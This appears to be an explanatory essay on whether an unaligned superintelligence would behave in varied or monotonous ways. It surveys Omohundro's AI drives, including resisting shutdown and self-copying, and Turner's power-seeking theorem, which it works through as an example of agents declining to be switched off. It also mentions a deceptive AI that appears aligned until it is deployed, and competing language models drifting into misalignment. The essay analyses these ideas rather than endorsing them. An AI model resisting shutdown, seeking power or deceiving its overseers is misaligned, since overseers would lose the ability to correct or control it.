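Even complete knowledge of the rules doesn't always let an agent foresee events. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* considers a ball bouncing between round disks. Someone who placed the ball with atomic precision could predict its position to within a centimetre for fewer than 12 bounces, because each bounce multiplies the error. An error the width of an atom that grew fivefold with every bounce would exceed two centimetres after 12 bounces. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*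 adds that no amount of intelligence can remove the uncertainty that quantum mechanics guarantees. An AI would therefore keep meeting situations it hadn't foreseen. But it might be able to handle them without new behaviour, just as a pinball player uses the same flippers however the ball bounces.

### Whether the goal would be simple

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources unless its designers took great care. The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* points out that existing chess programs don't behave like this. They don't protest when an opponent makes an illegal move, and they don't look for more games to win. Many different goals would lead to the same moves on a chessboard. Only a few of them would amount to trying to win in the wider world, and training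 on legal chess moves gives us no reason to expect one of those few.

The post responded to *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A staff member at the institute replied that the chess example was meant only to show that machines can beat people at a cognitive task and can pursue one end over many moves. On this reading, games show that a machine can pursue a goal single-mindedly, but not that a general AI would have a goal as simple as winning.

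Someone asked Yudkowsky whether an AI made of inscrutable neural networks, and spread too widely to coordinate, might develop a mixture of values that people would find amusing or cool. He said no, because "that's not how anything works".

*Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?* tries to reconstruct his reasoning. Evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, but it gave them simpler desires, such as the desire for sex, because an ape can't understand what a gene is. Training an AI is a similar search, and it will tend to settle on a simple goal that does well enough. Human values are complicated, so a search that favours simplicity would almost never find even an approximate copy of them.

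One reader objected that real training doesn't just favour the simplest goal. If part of a network develops a goal early, that part may influence what the network learns next and so preserve itself. The AI's values would then depend on the path training took, and it could end up with many values. Another reader suggested that human values may be less special than they look, and that curiosity and the pursuit of power could produce much of their apparent complexity.

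A third reader compared training to sending a rover to Mars, and argued that a small mistake in aiming at human values may lead to a near miss, which would keep some of what people care about. The post's author replied that a deceptive AI could appear to be on course until people deployed it, then pursue something unrelated.

The comparison with evolution somewhat supports the idea that an AI would have many values. Evolution also found simple desires that worked well enough, and it gave people dozens of them. The argument from simplicity is therefore better evidence that an AI's values would differ from ours than that it would have only one value.

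Having several values doesn't guarantee varied behaviour, though. Suppose an AI values a tonne of paperclips twice as much as a tonne of staples, and both need the same metal. If value rises in proportion to quantity, the AI should make only paperclips. It will make both if each additional tonne of either adds less value than the last. For example, if the total value is 2√*x* + √*y*, where *x* and *y* are the shares of metal that go into paperclips and staples, the best division is 80% paperclips and 20% staples. Even then, the AI might keep to the same division for ever.

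### Limits to technology

If technology has limits, an AI with any fixed goal will eventually run out of better methods, and after that it can only repeat the best ones. Physics sets some of these limits. A heat engine that takes in heat at temperature *T*ₕ and releases it at a lower temperature *T*꜀ can turn at most a fraction

1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ

of the heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Between 1,500 and 300 kelvin, the limit is 80%. An engine that already achieves 60% can therefore improve by at most a third between those temperatures, however intelligent its designer.

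The length of the search then matters less than what follows it. If an AI needed a million years to perfect its technology and used it for the next ten billion, it would spend about 0.01% of its history on discovery. A defender of variety could reply that a million years of invention would still be far longer than human history. The two sides might agree on all these facts and disagree only about whether to judge the AI by its total achievements or by a typical year.

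But a limit on performance doesn't determine the design. Two engines could come equally close to 80% and share almost no parts. An AI would also need to know it had reached the limit, which is hard when it isn't sure what actions are possible, as the *Arkanoid* records showed.

A best plan may not exist. Suppose a maximiser's resources grow by 1% a year for ever, and it has to choose the year in which it turns them all into paperclips. Waiting another year always gives it 1% more, so no year is best, and an AI that always waited would never make any paperclips. If growth eventually stops, this problem disappears, because the maximiser can expand for as long as that helps and then convert what it has.

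### Different goals, similar methods

Omohundro's chess robot and a paperclip maximiser would both acquire resources, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and matter. Philosophers and AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. Omohundro also expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have several other tendencies, including improving themselves, protecting themselves and using resources efficiently. He called these tendencies drives because they would be present unless something counteracted them.

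Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). To see how the proof works, suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off or stay on and choose among three lasting outcomes, A, B and C. Its goal assigns a reward to each of the four results. If being switched off is best, swapping its reward with A's gives a new goal for which A is best, so the agent should stay on. The same swap works with B and C, so every goal for which being switched off is best has three counterparts for which staying on is best. With 99 lasting outcomes instead of three, and all orderings of the rewards equally likely, only 1% of agents would accept being switched off.

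This result assumes that the world is finite, that the agent sees everything relevant and acts optimally, and that the options power opens up include copies of those it closes. The theorem also counts all the rearranged goals, including those that training would never produce. A 2022 follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli covers many agents that aren't optimal, but it doesn't show which goals real training tends to create.

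The same example supports both sides of the question of variety. Ninety-nine per cent of the agents make the same first choice, but then split evenly among 99 different outcomes. Instrumental convergence therefore makes agents with different goals look alike early on, while they gather resources. It doesn't imply that gathering resources is monotonous. The defender of variety expected a paperclip maximiser to be interesting because of its mining, science and warfare, which are the activities the theory predicts.

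### What competition removes

If several AIs compete, anything that doesn't help them survive may disappear. Nick Bostrom explored this in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one of his scenarios, people hand over more and more of their thinking to programs that aren't conscious, until no conscious beings remain. In another, beings that spend time on humour, art or play lose out to beings that only work. Bostrom considered whether such activities evolved partly as displays of ability. More advanced minds might be able to prove their abilities with less effort.

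Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) generalises the argument with an imaginary island of rats. The first arrivals have plenty of food and make art. Once the island is full, the rats that give up art to look for food have more surviving offspring, and eventually no artists are left, though no rat wanted this result.

A small disadvantage can nearly eliminate a behaviour if it lasts. Suppose half of a population uses 1% of its resources on art and therefore grows 1% less than the other half in every generation. After 1,000 generations, only about one individual in 23,000 will be an artist.

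Alexander names several things that have protected people from this so far, including spare resources and the ability to coordinate. He expects better technology to weaken these protections, because beings that can copy themselves quickly will use up any surplus. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, describes the feared outcome as a world where technology no longer improves and the surplus has run out. In that form, the argument from competition depends on the argument from technological limits. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander assumes complete selfishness, and that agents only 95% selfish could avoid many of his traps. Competing AIs might avoid them too, but only if selection didn't remove the 5% of unselfishness.

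*Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) compares unconstrained AIs to Spiegelman's monsters. In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues repeatedly copied a virus's genetic material in test tubes, and by the 74th transfer it had lost 83% of its length. Sotala suggests that AIs without the burden of respecting human life might similarly defeat those that try to protect people.

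The experiment was less harsh than the comparison implies. The virus lost most of its genes because the researchers supplied the copying enzyme and the raw materials, so it no longer had to infect bacteria. Core War programs, by contrast, have to survive attacks. AIs that had to find and defend their own ore couldn't drop those abilities so easily.

Competition may also remove qualities that people value without making behaviour less varied. Bostrom's scenarios keep producing complex and intelligent organisation but lose everything that makes it worth having. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* points to a 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou, who use the term "Moloch's Bargain" for the way language models can become misaligned with human interests when they compete for customers, voters and readers. Such models could still behave in varied ways, since a deceptive advertisement can be as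 inventive as an honest one.

### Distance, drift and war

*The Last Paperclip* gives the fullest picture of how a maximiser could stay varied. In the story, an AI called A spreads across billions of light years, so its parts can't stay in constant agreement. Their values drift slightly, and they disagree about the best design for a probe. Because they never find a conclusive answer, some of these disagreements turn into something like religious wars, though these never threaten paperclip production. Different probes explore, fight, make paperclips or keep clouds of paperclips from collapsing under their own gravity.

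Even far apart, identical copies that faced identical conditions could use the same rule to break ties, such as always choosing the first option on a list. To differ, they would have to face different conditions or, like Rothschild's shops, learn separately. Both seem likely across billions of light years, but the differences could be as small as a preference for one alloy.

A also fights a rival AI, D, that protects humans. Neither can win completely while even one of the other's self-copying probes survives. But once one side has settled a star system, the other can hardly ever take it, so they fight mainly along a front. Suppose an AI controlled a sphere with a radius of 1,000 light years and the fighting affected a layer ten light years deep. That layer would contain 3% of the volume, or 0.3% if the radius were ten times as large. In most of its territory, the AI would have no reason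 to change its behaviour except to supply the front.

The cleverer side doesn't necessarily win, either. A gains the upper hand because it expanded towards the centre of the galaxy, where there is more matter. Similarly, the forum post that compared AlphaZero with a general AI estimated that a grandmaster would easily win if AlphaZero started without its queen. If resources decide such wars, the winning strategy might be to expand quickly in the right direction, which needn't be interesting.

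Arun's *Let's make paperclips!* reaches a conclusion similar to the story's, with two arguments. If no central authority enforces the goal, machines that use slightly more of their resources to copy themselves and slightly less to make paperclips will spread. Some might save metal by making smaller paperclips. Eventually paperclip production could become a useless inherited habit. If a central authority does enforce the goal, the machines would resemble the cells of one body, but some would go wrong, like cancer cells. The authority wouldn't remove them all if removing them used more resources than tolerating them, so an ecosystem of rogue machines could survive inside the larger system.

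The reader who doubted that the probes in *The Last Paperclip* would start to evolve pointed to two obstacles. An AI could protect its designs with cryptographic signatures, and a 256-bit check would miss only about one in 10^77 random copying errors. There may also be too few generations for evolution. If the number of probes doubled in each round of copying, 37 rounds would produce more probes than the roughly 100 billion stars in our galaxy.

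Having so few generations would also weaken Alexander's argument. If artists began as half the population and grew 1% less in each round, they would still make up 41% of it after 37 rounds. Until the probes began to compete for what was left, selection would have little time to create new forms of life or remove wasteful habits. Signatures wouldn't stop an AI from changing its designs on purpose. Arun suggests that it might run machines with different software and keep whatever worked best, as the AZdb chess team did with its players.

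Arun's main analogy is with evolution, which selected living things only for how well they multiplied, yet led to friendship, science and music. But people enjoy music because evolution did not make them care only about multiplying, whereas a paperclip maximiser by definition cares only about its goal. The analogy therefore works best in Arun's scenario without a central authority, where the machines stop being paperclip maximisers.

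Much in the story also supports the sceptic. The vast majority of A's probes simply make paperclips. The final chapter follows a probe that spends most of its early existence flying through space without thinking. It later waits beside a black hole for far longer than its journey took, collecting enough energy for one more paperclip every few eons.

### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write about a person with far more than human intelligence. His editor replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The AI alignment reference site Arbital named *Vingean uncertainty* after him. If you could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated Kasparov, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they could predict that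 it would try to win and would probably succeed. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as a chess program gets stronger, we become more certain of the result and less certain of its next move.

Whole games are far harder to predict than single moves. Someone who guesses each of a program's moves correctly half the time has about one chance in a trillion of guessing forty in a row. The same person might still be 99% sure the program will win.

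This uncertainty differs from randomness, as Arbital shows with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each move, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. You are equally uncertain about both players' next moves, but you should expect RandomBlue to play much worse. If you gave terrible blunders a total probability of 2% on every move, RandomBlue would have about a 55% chance of making at least one in 40 moves. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed.

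If Deep Blue played the same game every day, it would surprise you only once. Vingean uncertainty is therefore a reason to expect surprises from a very capable AI, but not variety. The uncertainty also depends on how rich the domain is, and Arbital makes an exception for domains so simple and closed that we already know the best play.

The comparison between chess and the world is also limited because chess is a much smaller domain. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but can be sure that it won't reach out and knock the board over. An AI that acted in the world would have no such boundary. Observers could still predict some of what it would build, because instrumental convergence applies to machines as well as plans. If people found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess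 that the cables carried power without knowing what the machine was for. They might also see thousands of different machines and correctly predict that all of them harvested energy.

### Variety without value

Some people find large-scale engineering attractive in itself. One reader of *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?* admitted to an instinctive "wow, cool" at the thought of warp drives and Dyson spheres (structures that surround a star to collect its light), but said this didn't mean placing much value on such a future. The post's author agreed that competing AI empires would be slightly cool, but suspected that the idea of a space empire already includes much of what people care about. The most efficient way to use a galaxy might have none of the features that make science fiction enjoyable.

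Another reader asked why anyone should care whether interesting things happen after all the humans are dead. The author replied that "interesting" had meant at least slightly valuable by human standards, and that a future with a happy AI civilisation would be better than one with only paperclips. This comparison is about what the AIs experience, because a civilisation of machines that felt nothing could be just as inventive without being happy.

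Arun accepts that a system indifferent to human life would be catastrophic for humanity. He expects cooperating machines to develop counterparts of love and friendship that work in similar ways, but he leaves open whether the machines would have inner lives.

In *The Last Paperclip*, the AI's probes tell stories because stories carry useful information back to the rest of A, though a plain report could presumably do the same job. *The Last Paperclip* also adds feelings that the AI's goal doesn't require. When the black hole explodes and releases its energy, the probe feels a rush of joy, which the narrator calls "inexplicable".
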